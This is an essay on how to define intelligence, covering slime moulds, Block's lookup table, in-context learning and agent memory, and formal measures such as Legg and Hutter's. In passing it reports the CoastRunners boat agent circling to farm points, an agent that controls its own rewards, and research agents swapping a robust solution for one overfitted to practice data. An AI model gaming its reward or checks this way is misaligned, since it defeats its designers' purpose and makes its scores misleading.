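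Other experiments do show slime moulds learning from experience. Slime moulds avoid quinine, which is bitter, but come to ignore it after repeated exposure. Biologists call this habituation. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes something similar in *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, which learns to ignore a harmless touch. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning in a way that covers such cases. A system learns when a stimulus changes its internal state and it then responds differently, and appropriately, to the same stimulus.

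Habituation is a modest kind of learning, but it modifies an old adjustment, so the slime mould passes Romanes's criterion. Romanes refused to attribute a mind to Carter's amoeba because nothing showed that it could learn, an objection that would be harder to make against the slime mould. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) have since modelled the process mathematically in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, which requires no assumption about what the cell feels.

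### The machine that looks everything up

The best-known version of the idea that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies is a thought experiment in Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block considers a definition much like Bryson's, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He preferred "capacity" to "disposition" because a clever person who pretends to be stupid could reply sensibly but doesn't.

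Block then imagines programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour.

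Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the programmers would have to consider 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence should hold in every possible case.

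That is a good reply to a philosopher analysing the concept of intelligence. It is weaker against Bryson, who chose her terms for discussing real machines and insists that computation takes time, space and energy. No real machine could store the table, so none has the capacity. Block discusses a similar defence, which adds to the definition that the resources a system needs must not grow explosively. He thinks that anyone who adds this has conceded his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system. Bryson concedes less with "right time", because it sets a deadline without specifying how the system should meet it. But if physics allowed a machine to store a table that large and answer from it promptly, she would have to call the machine intelligent.

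The machine does not learn, because nothing in the table ever changes. If the judge says in the first minute that a "blick" is a wet dog and asks ten minutes later what a blick smells like, the machine can answer sensibly from the stored conversations that begin with this explanation. An observer could easily think the machine had made a new adjustment as a result of its own experience, but the programmers prepared every adjustment in advance.

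### Does the word "cognitive" answer the critics?

The definition counts thermostats as intelligent, so it may seem too broad to be about intelligence at all. Bryson uses a separate word, "cognitive", for systems that learn, which distinguishes the dog from the thermostat, as her critics would want. But "cognitive" does not mean "very intelligent", because whether a system learns is separate from how well it performs. The slime mould is cognitive, while a chess program that beats every human player by fixed rules is not. Bryson herself counts fixed systems as AI, and companies have used such "expert systems" since at least the 1980s to check circuit boards and detect credit card fraud.

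Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, describes three levels of intelligence. "Immediate" intelligence is choosing the best action given what a system senses, its memory and its goals. "Cumulative" adds learning over a lifetime. "Full-spectrum" adds much of what people have, including language, self-awareness, feelings and collaboration. Each level is an ideal that real systems approximate, so the scheme allows for degrees, which Bryson's two words do not. The third level probably contains most of what her critics find missing in a thermostat, though Rosenbloom admits that any such list is somewhat ad hoc.

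Breadth alone does not make a definition bad. People say that glaciers and cheetahs both move, and nobody concludes that glaciers are fast. But someone who hears that a machine is intelligent may wrongly assume that it learns, understands or copes with surprises. Bryson's extra word prevents the mistake about learning but not the other two. It also provides no way to judge which of two learners is better. For that comparison, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

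### When the right thing is to do nothing

Bryson's condition that making no change in behaviour would be worse causes trouble when staying put is the right thing to do.

A fawn that stops grazing and freezes when a fox appears meets the definition because it has changed its behaviour. Read literally, the definition does not apply at that moment to a fawn that was already lying still and stays still while the fox passes. It also does not apply to a doctor at the moment she examines a harmless lump and decides to leave it alone, as she did last year, although her decision may have taken more intelligence than an operation would.

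A working thermostat and a broken one may both leave the boiler off in a warm room, but only the working one would switch it on if the room cooled. The condition therefore makes more sense when applied to the whole range of contexts a system may meet than to each context separately. A system is then intelligent if it does the right thing across a range of contexts, including some where carrying on as before would be worse. This version includes the fawn and the doctor, and still excludes a rock that happens to lie in a good place.

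AI agents sometimes fail because they keep changing a solution when they should stop. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited time to build models that predict data. Some agents found a robust solution, then replaced it with one that fitted the data they had been practising on but did worse on hidden test data.

### What a language model starts with

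A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers usually train the model further on examples and on rewards for good answers. They then stop adjusting the parameters and release the model.

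Such a model can take in text, respond with text and, as an agent, run commands on a computer. Its parameters link what it receives to what it does, so it meets Bryson's definition, and in far more contexts than a thermostat does. It cannot be Block's machine, because its parameters could not hold 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations and it has to compute its replies instead.

It is less obvious whether training counts as the model's inheritance or its own experience. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give good reasons to compare it to inheritance in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*". Engineers collect the data, decide the order of training and design the reward for each stage, so the learning is "outsourced" to people. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can choose to try it out, watch another child or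 follow an adult's instructions. On this view, a newly released model is like a newly hatched chick, and its training is like the evolution that produced the chick.

But evolution works by selecting among many individuals over generations, while training changes one system step by step in response to its own errors. Training is closer to Thorndike's cat 12 learning to escape from its box, especially when the model tries out answers and receives rewards. Rosenbloom takes a middle view, calling pretraining an approximation to lifelong learning because all the learning is over before the real work begins.

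Lamarckian heredity, in which offspring can inherit what their parents acquired, fits language models better. According to Forsdyke, Romanes clung too closely to this side of Darwin's thinking. A puppy does not inherit its mother's lessons about meat, but every copy of a language model inherits everything the system learned from experience in training.

An observer who applies Romanes's criterion to a released copy should therefore treat the results of training as inherited, because they were in place when the copy was first switched on, just as the tendency to peck was in place when the chick hatched. The observer should judge the copy by whether it makes any new adjustments after that.

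### Learning with fixed parameters

Suppose a user gives a model twenty sentences in an invented language, with translations, and then asks it to translate a new one. If the examples improve the model's translation, researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same. "Context" here means the text the model has received, which is narrower than Bryson's meaning. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses "in-context learning" broadly, for a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

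*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) objects to treating this ability as somewhat magical. Researchers were already describing "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network to work out new numerical relationships from examples in its input. Language models are trained to predict the next word of a text, and each new word shows whether the last prediction was right. A model predicts better if it can use earlier parts of a text to correct its predictions about later parts, so training on enormous amounts of text can teach it a procedure for learning as well as facts.

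One might object that a system whose parameters do not change cannot have learned anything. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have a mathematical reply. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer called attention combines information from different parts of the text and passes the result to a small network. Let *a* be what attention passes on when the model receives only the question, and *a*′ what it passes on when the model also receives the examples. The small network begins by multiplying its input by a grid of stored numbers, *W*. The result with the examples is the same as the result without them if *W* changes by a certain amount:

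*Wa*′ = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), which is the difference the examples made. Supplying examples therefore has the same effect on this answer as making a simple change to the parameters without supplying examples.

This is a good reason not to decide the question only by whether the parameters change. But the equation does not show that the model has learned, because misleading examples or random words would also be equivalent to some change in *W*. The change also depends on the question, since *a* appears in the formula, so the model does not acquire a single lasting update that it could apply to all later questions. Evidence of learning still has to come from what the model does, such as translating new sentences correctly after the examples and badly without them.

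By this standard, in-context learning produces new adjustments. They disappear when the conversation ends unless something stores them, but Romanes did not say how long an adjustment had to last. A chick that learned to avoid caterpillars would still have learned even if it forgot by the next morning.

### Agents that keep notes

Developers can make the changes last longer by surrounding a model with software that saves notes, files or past conversations and feeds them back in later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes such a learner as having two parts, the model's parameters, θ, and a stored state, *s*. Experience, *e*, can change either part. When the developers keep the parameters fixed, an update *U* changes only the state:

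*U*(θ, *s*, *e*) = (θ, *s*′)

Most agents that researchers have tested for learning on the job keep their parameters fixed and rely on notes or a long history. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) discusses training the benefits of experience into the parameters instead, so that the agent no longer needs the notes.

A high score does not show that an agent has learned from its notes, because it might have done just as well without them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each system on the same problems with and without its history. One task was to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, using as few queries as possible. The table names were deliberately obscure, and prices were in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. An agent that remembered these quirks could answer later questions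 with fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agent had learned was now wrong.

They measured gain as a share of the improvement available to each system:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, had a gain of 25.4% across six kinds of task. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with a more elaborate memory system, which cost the most to run. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong, and the best system learned almost nothing on a task about epidemiological studies. Still, most of the systems did better with their history than without it, so they meet Romanes's criterion in at least some contexts.

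Qin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for machine-learning research, with newer models among the five agents. In one condition the agent kept its files and conversation from task to task, and in the other it started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the agents that kept their history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished substantially better with its history, by 7.6 points, while the stronger Opus 5 finished slightly worse. Most of these comparisons used only one pair of runs, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

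Experience had mainly helped the agents get started. The advantage disappeared for all five once the researchers controlled for how soon each agent produced its first working solution and how good that solution was. The researchers also gave some agents notes from an unrelated series of tasks, much as Tiunova and colleagues offered their chicks a bead of another colour. For two of the four models tested, unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did, so an agent may benefit from having notes without benefiting from their content.

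*Continual Learning Exam* tested agents on longer sequences of professional work, with 120 tasks of five levels each. An agent had to pass one level to reach the next, and later levels drew on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt at each. Long sequences of related work were therefore still difficult for agents in October 2026. The result is weaker evidence about learning, since an agent with no memory of earlier levels might still have the skill to pass some later ones.

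Dupoux and colleagues claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Given these results, that is too strong for an agent with a memory, though it remains true of the model's parameters. Their broader complaint holds up better, because the gains are patchy and people still design the software that decides when an agent saves and retrieves its notes.

### Who is the learner?

Romanes asked whether an organism learns from "its own individual experience". With a dog, it is clear who the individual is, but a company may run thousands of copies of one language model at once, all with the same parameters. If a user corrects one copy, that does not change the others or the copy the same user uses in a new conversation the next day.

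A model's notes can also remain after the model is no longer used, or pass to another model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed parameters and a memory store. A store built from experience raised the success rate on a single attempt from about 6% to about 10%, and one built from instruction raised it to about 17%. The researchers also let one model read the store that another had built. If the second model then does better, it has benefited from the first model's experience.

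Slime moulds raise the same difficulty. A piece cut from one becomes an independent clone within minutes. *On Having No Head* describes an experiment in which a mould was divided in two and the halves continued to explore in similar ways even when apart. Cells can also fuse, and the fused cell can keep a response that only one of the originals had learned, such as ignoring quinine. It would be odd to say that the other cell learned this from its own experience.

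The most useful definition of the individual is whatever carries the effects of an experience forward to a later action. In a single conversation, that is the model together with the text so far. For an agent with a memory store, it is the model together with the store. The parameters alone carry nothing forward from use, so they are not the learner, although people usually mean the parameters when they name a model. A second model that reads the first one's notes learns something from them, but it did not have the experience they describe.

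With that settled, and still leaving aside Romanes's requirement that the learner be alive, the cases come out as follows.

| | Does it meet Bryson's definition? | Does it pass Romanes's learning criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat | Yes | No |
| Plant turning to light | Yes | Not by turning to light, though some plants may learn in other ways |
| Slime mould in a maze | Yes | The maze does not test this, but habituation to quinine passes |
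| Block's lookup table | Yes, if anyone could build it | No, though it would appear to |
| Language model | Yes, in many contexts | The parameters alone do not, but the model with its conversation or memory store can |

### Why learning is not evidence of a machine's mind

Romanes took learning as evidence of mind because he thought inherited machinery could not provide for changes to itself. He compared reflexes to a machine that always responds in the same way. If all machinery were like that, a creature that learned would have to be more than machinery.

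Machine learning shows that a machine can make new adjustments as a result of its own experience. In a simple spam filter, a programmer writes a rule that makes the computer count the words in messages the user marks as junk and give those words more weight next time, without knowing what the words will be. After a month, two copies of the filter may treat the same message differently because their owners marked different messages. Anyone who reads the rule can see how this happens without supposing that the filter is conscious.

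Bryson stresses that every learning machine has a part that people designed. Before a machine can learn, somebody has to connect a source of data to a place where the results can be stored. The designers of a spam filter plan for the filter to change, but leave the details to experience. The programmers of Block's machine also plan every detail, including what it should say after a lesson about blicks. Romanes thought heredity could provide for neither the change nor its details, but an inherited nervous system could work like the filter.

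Romanes could reply that he was writing only about living organisms, but then his inference would depend heavily on the animal's likeness to a human being. That likeness may be good evidence of a mind in a dog, but it is much weaker evidence in a slime mould, which is alive and learns but has no nervous system. He would have had to either grant the slime mould a mind or admit that he was relying mainly on the likeness.

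Machines might have minds even though this inference fails, since Romanes himself allowed that a creature could be conscious without passing his test.

Block, by contrast, thought that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could have intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even though the parents did much to produce it. His claim concerns who deserves credit for a clever answer, and it could be true of a machine that feels nothing.

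## Who decides what the right thing is, and in which contexts?

A thermostat that starts the boiler whenever the room falls below 20 degrees does the right thing for a family at home in January. If the family has gone away for a month, starting the boiler wastes gas. The thermostat senses the temperature and acts on it equally well in both cases, but whether its action is right depends on what somebody wants from the heating.

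Anyone who applies Bryson's short definition has to choose a standard of rightness and a range of contexts, because the definition includes neither. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have made very different choices, and these choices can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent.

### Survival and reproduction

Biologists can judge an animal's action to be right if it tends to help the animal survive and leave offspring or, for a worker bee that leaves none, if it helps the bee's relatives do so. They can apply this standard without knowing what the animal wants.

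Evolutionary success is a poor measure of intelligence, though. Legg and Hutter point out that if survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. The standard also misjudges individuals. A couple who decide not to have children and carefully use contraception for thirty years have achieved what they planned, yet they have failed if success is measured by offspring. Natural selection may explain why people can plan, but it doesn't follow that they plan in order to leave offspring.

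Survival doesn't settle which contexts count, either. Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, describe California ground squirrels that chew up discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies, which hides their scent from snakes. The same squirrels freeze in front of oncoming cars. Freezing is the right response to the predators it evolved against, which notice movement, but it is often fatal on a road. Anyone judging how well the squirrels respond to danger has to decide how much weight to give each setting.

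### Assigned objectives

Engineers can choose the standard themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that bring it more numerical rewards. The designer writes the rule that gives out the rewards, and the right action is the one expected to bring the largest total. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, discusses the hypothesis he proposed with three colleagues that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and the abilities that go with it.

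The rule may not match the designer's purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that the program still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

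The program did the right thing at the right time according to the objective the researchers had assigned, since it timed its turns to match the return of the targets. But it raced very badly, so its high score was not evidence of skill at racing. Calling the program stupid would also be a mistake, because the error was in the reward rule.

A whole field can make the same kind of error. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) recalls that the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy had hoped that chess programs would teach researchers about the mechanisms of human thought. Instead, competition and commerce led people to build programs that won by examining enormous numbers of positions. He compares this to geneticists holding fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them.

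Legg and Hutter consider an extreme case, an agent with complete control over its own rewards. The perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they liken to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system, outside the agent, that interprets the state of the world and gives out rewards. This would stop the agent from rewarding itself directly, but it would not have helped with the boat, which exploited the scoring rule without tampering with it.

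### Does a thermostat have a goal?

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and found that many also tie success to a goal. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for example, refers to whatever a person wants to attain in life. An observer can usually learn what a person wants by asking, but cannot do this with a machine such as a thermostat.

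Sutton's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton*, notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, that on this view whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it. Someone who lives in a house can best understand its thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if people can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

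Observers can't attribute just any goal they like, because attributing a goal is a way of making predictions, and predictions can fail. Suppose someone stands a hot lamp next to the thermostat. An observer who thinks the thermostat's goal is a warm room will expect the boiler to come on as the room gets colder. The boiler stays off because the lamp warms the metal strip inside the thermostat, so "It keeps the strip at 20 degrees" is the better description. Similarly, an observer who thinks the boat is trying to win will expect it to head for the finish, while one who thinks it is after points will expect it to keep circling. Binet's paramecia seemed to seek food, but an observer who attributed that goal to them would not predict that they stay just as long by a piece of blotting paper.

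The goal that best predicts a system's behavior may therefore be one that nobody wanted it to have. With the lamp beside it, the thermostat responds correctly to the temperature of its strip but fails to warm the room as its owner intended.

Defining a system's goal as whatever its behaviour brings about also risks circularity, because every system would then succeed. Even a beginner who loses every game of chess would count as achieving her goal. Sutton's test offers some protection against this. If we suppose that the beginner wants to win, we can explain why she studies her defeats, avoids mistakes she has noticed and gradually takes longer to lose. We can't explain this by supposing that she wants to lose. There is much less evidence to go on when a system never changes and nobody can question it.

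In H. Nakashima's definition, included in Legg and Hutter's collection, an intelligent system acquires its own criteria of what is proper as it processes information. This raises the further question of whether intelligence includes judging goals.

### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a goal by including all of them. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and turn it into a formula.

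In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Rewards take the place of instructions, because an experimenter can't explain a task to a cat or to most machines. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, with a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess 1, which is right half the time. If it notices a bias in the coins, it should change its guess. Nearly any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. The environment includes the rule for giving rewards, so it also includes the goal.

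The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. This keeps the scores finite, and it means they don't have to decide separately how much less later rewards should count.

Legg and Hutter use expected reward because the right choice can turn out badly. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hadn't seen the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Bryson's "right thing" could mean either the best choice on the evidence or the choice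 that works out best. The first reading is better for a definition of intelligence, since the second would count luck as intelligence.

The last step is to combine the scores. There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot give them all equal weight. They use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked on a test to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but someone who answered 58 would fail the test. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to favour agents that prefer simple hypotheses.

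They measure simplicity by *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. This quantity is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print it, whereas most irregular strings need a program about as long as the string itself. Each additional bit halves the weight of an environment, so the weight is 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The intelligence of an agent π is then

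Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

where *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep to the limit on rewards, μ is one of those environments, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in it.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence by this measure because it plays superbly in one environment with a small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. A program that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to get the larger reward on the way down, while a program that considers only the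 next reward stays at the bottom.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose that only two environments count, a maze with *K* = 3 and a number puzzle with *K* = 5. Their weights are 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8, and 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 on the puzzle, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Their totals are:

- A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.119
- B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.094

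A is the more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. A language with a built-in command for drawing grids makes mazes short to describe, and one with built-in arithmetic does the same for number puzzles. Legg and Hutter call the idealised computer that fixes the language the reference machine. A different reference machine could swap the two values of *K*, and then the totals would be:

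- A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.053
- B: 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.141

B now leads by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed in any way.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They point out that a program for one machine will run on another if a translating program of fixed length is added, so the two values of *K* for any environment differ by at most that length. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly capable agents, and found that natural choices had little effect on the ranking of their simple agents. But a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the order of A and B, and few translating programs are that short. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved a much more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any agent that a computer can run, there is some reference machine on which it scores as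 close to the maximum as one likes.

The formula therefore moves the choice of goals into the choice of a reference machine. This is an improvement in one respect, because the choice is explicit and applies to every agent alike. But nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed from related ideas, avoids this problem by also counting how long a program takes to run. In the test, people or machines continue series such as *a, d, g, j*, and each question has a level of complexity. Legg and Hutter object that it tests only prediction, and that succeeding in the world takes more than being a good observer.

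### Learning efficiently, and learning with too little

Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limits anyway, there is no need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

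François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), disagrees about one resource, experience. Designers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty practice games and the other after twenty million. They have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

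Legg and Hutter's formula covers part of this, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward along the way. But it also fully counts knowledge that the designer put in. Block's lookup table, which stores a reply for every conversation, could score very well if anyone could build it, and Legg and Hutter accept that. By Chollet's definition, the table has acquired nothing and deserves almost no credit. To apply this definition, someone has to find out what a system knew at the start, which is hard with a chimpanzee from the forest and harder with a language model whose training data include much of the public internet. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks.

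The computer scientist Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence more strictly, as a system's ability to adapt when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems it faces. Such a system has limited speed and memory. It must accept new tasks at any moment, including ones its designers did not foresee, and its answers lose value the longer they take. It can't consider every possibility, so its answer is never guaranteed to be the best one.

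Wang says an individual adapts when it uses its own past experience to prepare for the future. He specifies that this refers to the attempt, not the result. A chick that has learned to avoid banded caterpillars has adapted, even if every banded caterpillar it meets afterward is harmless. For Wang, the right thing is what experience best supports in the time available, much as "yes" was the right answer to the thirteenth note.

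For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. By his definition, thermostats and ordinary sorting programs have no intelligence. He thinks instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and that neither is useful in a chaotic one.

Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's ideal agent would work out every possible future and pick the best, which is not what people usually mean by solving a problem intelligently. He adds that every test of intelligence he knows of has a time limit, stated or not. The example of the rat does not really address his objection, because he never claims that an agent deserves more credit for having a smaller brain, only that intelligence is for coping with scarcity. Bryson's definition is closer to Wang's on this point, since "the right time" makes sense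 only for an agent that can be too late.

### Bees and composers

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence, but they think his definition leaves out some intelligent creatures, such as the honeybee. A honeybee finds its way by landmarks and the position of the sun, uses the polarisation of light on overcast days, and tracks the speed and direction of its flight. Because it has so many methods, it rarely lacks what it needs to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin call an animal like this a Resilient Expert and distinguish it from a nematode worm or a shellfish fixed to a rock, which also seldom runs short, but only because it needs so little.

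They also describe a Fragile Genius, a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. He copes badly with scarcity and depends on other people to protect him from it. They suggest that most modern people are in a similar position, since few of us could build a shelter or treat an injury without our culture and technology. They propose that the definition give more weight to the complexity of the tasks a system can perform and to its success at them.

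Neither example is decisive. Wang applies his condition to a creature's whole situation, not to every task, and a bee has to learn the landmarks around its hive, just as the composer had to learn to write for an orchestra. Crosby and Shevlin are more persuasive when they imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. Wang would have to say that such a being stops being intelligent once it no longer needs to adapt, which few people would accept.

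Giving weight to success, however, requires somebody to decide which successes count. The composer qualifies because his goal is "particularly impressive or complex". Researchers might find a way to measure complexity, but how impressive a symphony is depends on the listener.

Wang accepts that people comparing definitions cannot avoid a similar choice. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he wants a definition to be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. These aims conflict, and he says that each researcher weighs them subjectively. Legg and Hutter's formula does very well on exactness and simplicity, while Wang's definition probably does better on ordinary usage.

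### Otto's notebook

All these definitions treat intelligence as something an agent takes with it from one context to the next. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) rejects this, defining intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and arguing that it belongs to an agent together with its context. The paper compares the agent and its context to a circuit of a battery, a wire and a socket. The circuit will light any bulb screwed into it, but none of its parts can do so alone.

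Their main example is a man with Alzheimer's disease, whom they call Otto, trying to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but the street grid limits how far astray he can go, and he eventually arrives. If he carries a notebook of directions, he succeeds more often. On a hike in the woods without his phone, he wanders at random and can't get back to his car. His memory is equally poor in all three cases, so the difference must come from the street grid, the notebook and the woods.

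Barack and Jaegle raise a good objection to their own argument. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant, so it's unclear why Otto's notebook should be part of what is intelligent. They answer that we should leave out whatever the agent needs for every kind of task. Otto needs oxygen to play tennis as much as to find the museum, so oxygen doesn't count, but the notebook does because it helps him find his way in particular. This rule gives odd results elsewhere. A swimmer needs water to swim but not to play chess, so the rule would make the water part of what can swim, although only the swimmer can swim. Barack and Jaegle admit that their conditions will not settle every case.

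Their view fits some machines better than it fits swimmers. McCarthy describes MYCIN, a program from 1974 that worked out which bacteria had infected a patient's blood and recommended a treatment. When people kept within its limits, it outperformed medical students and practising doctors. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, death or recovery. McCarthy writes that the usefulness of such systems depends on the common sense of their users. It would be misleading to credit MYCIN alone with good medical decisions, because a doctor had to judge whether its advice made sense for the patient. It would also be misleading to give an AI agent all the credit for its results if it works much better with a store of notes than without one.

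### Can a common measure survive?

Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can rank all agents. They compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but do terribly on a test of the skills that Fred's world required. Raising Fred in George's world wouldn't settle the matter either. Fred succeeded partly because he could submit to a master for many years, which might help or hinder him in George's world.

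They apply the same argument to every test that claims to measure general intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's sum. Such a test measures how well an agent performs one task, scoring highly on that test. If agent A gets 1.0 on one task and 0 on another, while agent B gets 0.5 on both, they count as equally intelligent if the tasks are weighted equally, and any other weighting favours one of them.

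The opposite assumption is common in discussions of AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls it the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on this model, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be represented as a single quantity.

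There are good reasons to want a common measure. Legg and Hutter want one so that researchers can compare new algorithms directly, which IQ scores don't allow because they only rank a person against other people. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems also needs to compare them, and knowing that each is intelligent in its own way wouldn't help it choose.

Most of these needs are compatible with what is right in Barack and Jaegle's argument. An experimenter can give Otto and another visitor the same notebook in the same city. If the other visitor reaches the museum more often, the difference lies in the two people, even though both needed the notebook. Barack and Jaegle allow such comparisons when the tasks and context are held fixed. The hospital can make the same kind of comparison using its own patients and doctors.

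Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If A had scored at least as well as B in both environments and better in one, no choice of reference machine could have put B ahead. Several of Legg and Hutter's simple agents come close to this. A program that remembers two steps can exploit every regularity that a program with a one-step memory can, and others too. It is therefore too strong to call all agents "incommensurable", but the word is a fair description of pairs with different strengths, such as Fred and George, whose order depends on how much each strength counts. Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to rank species.

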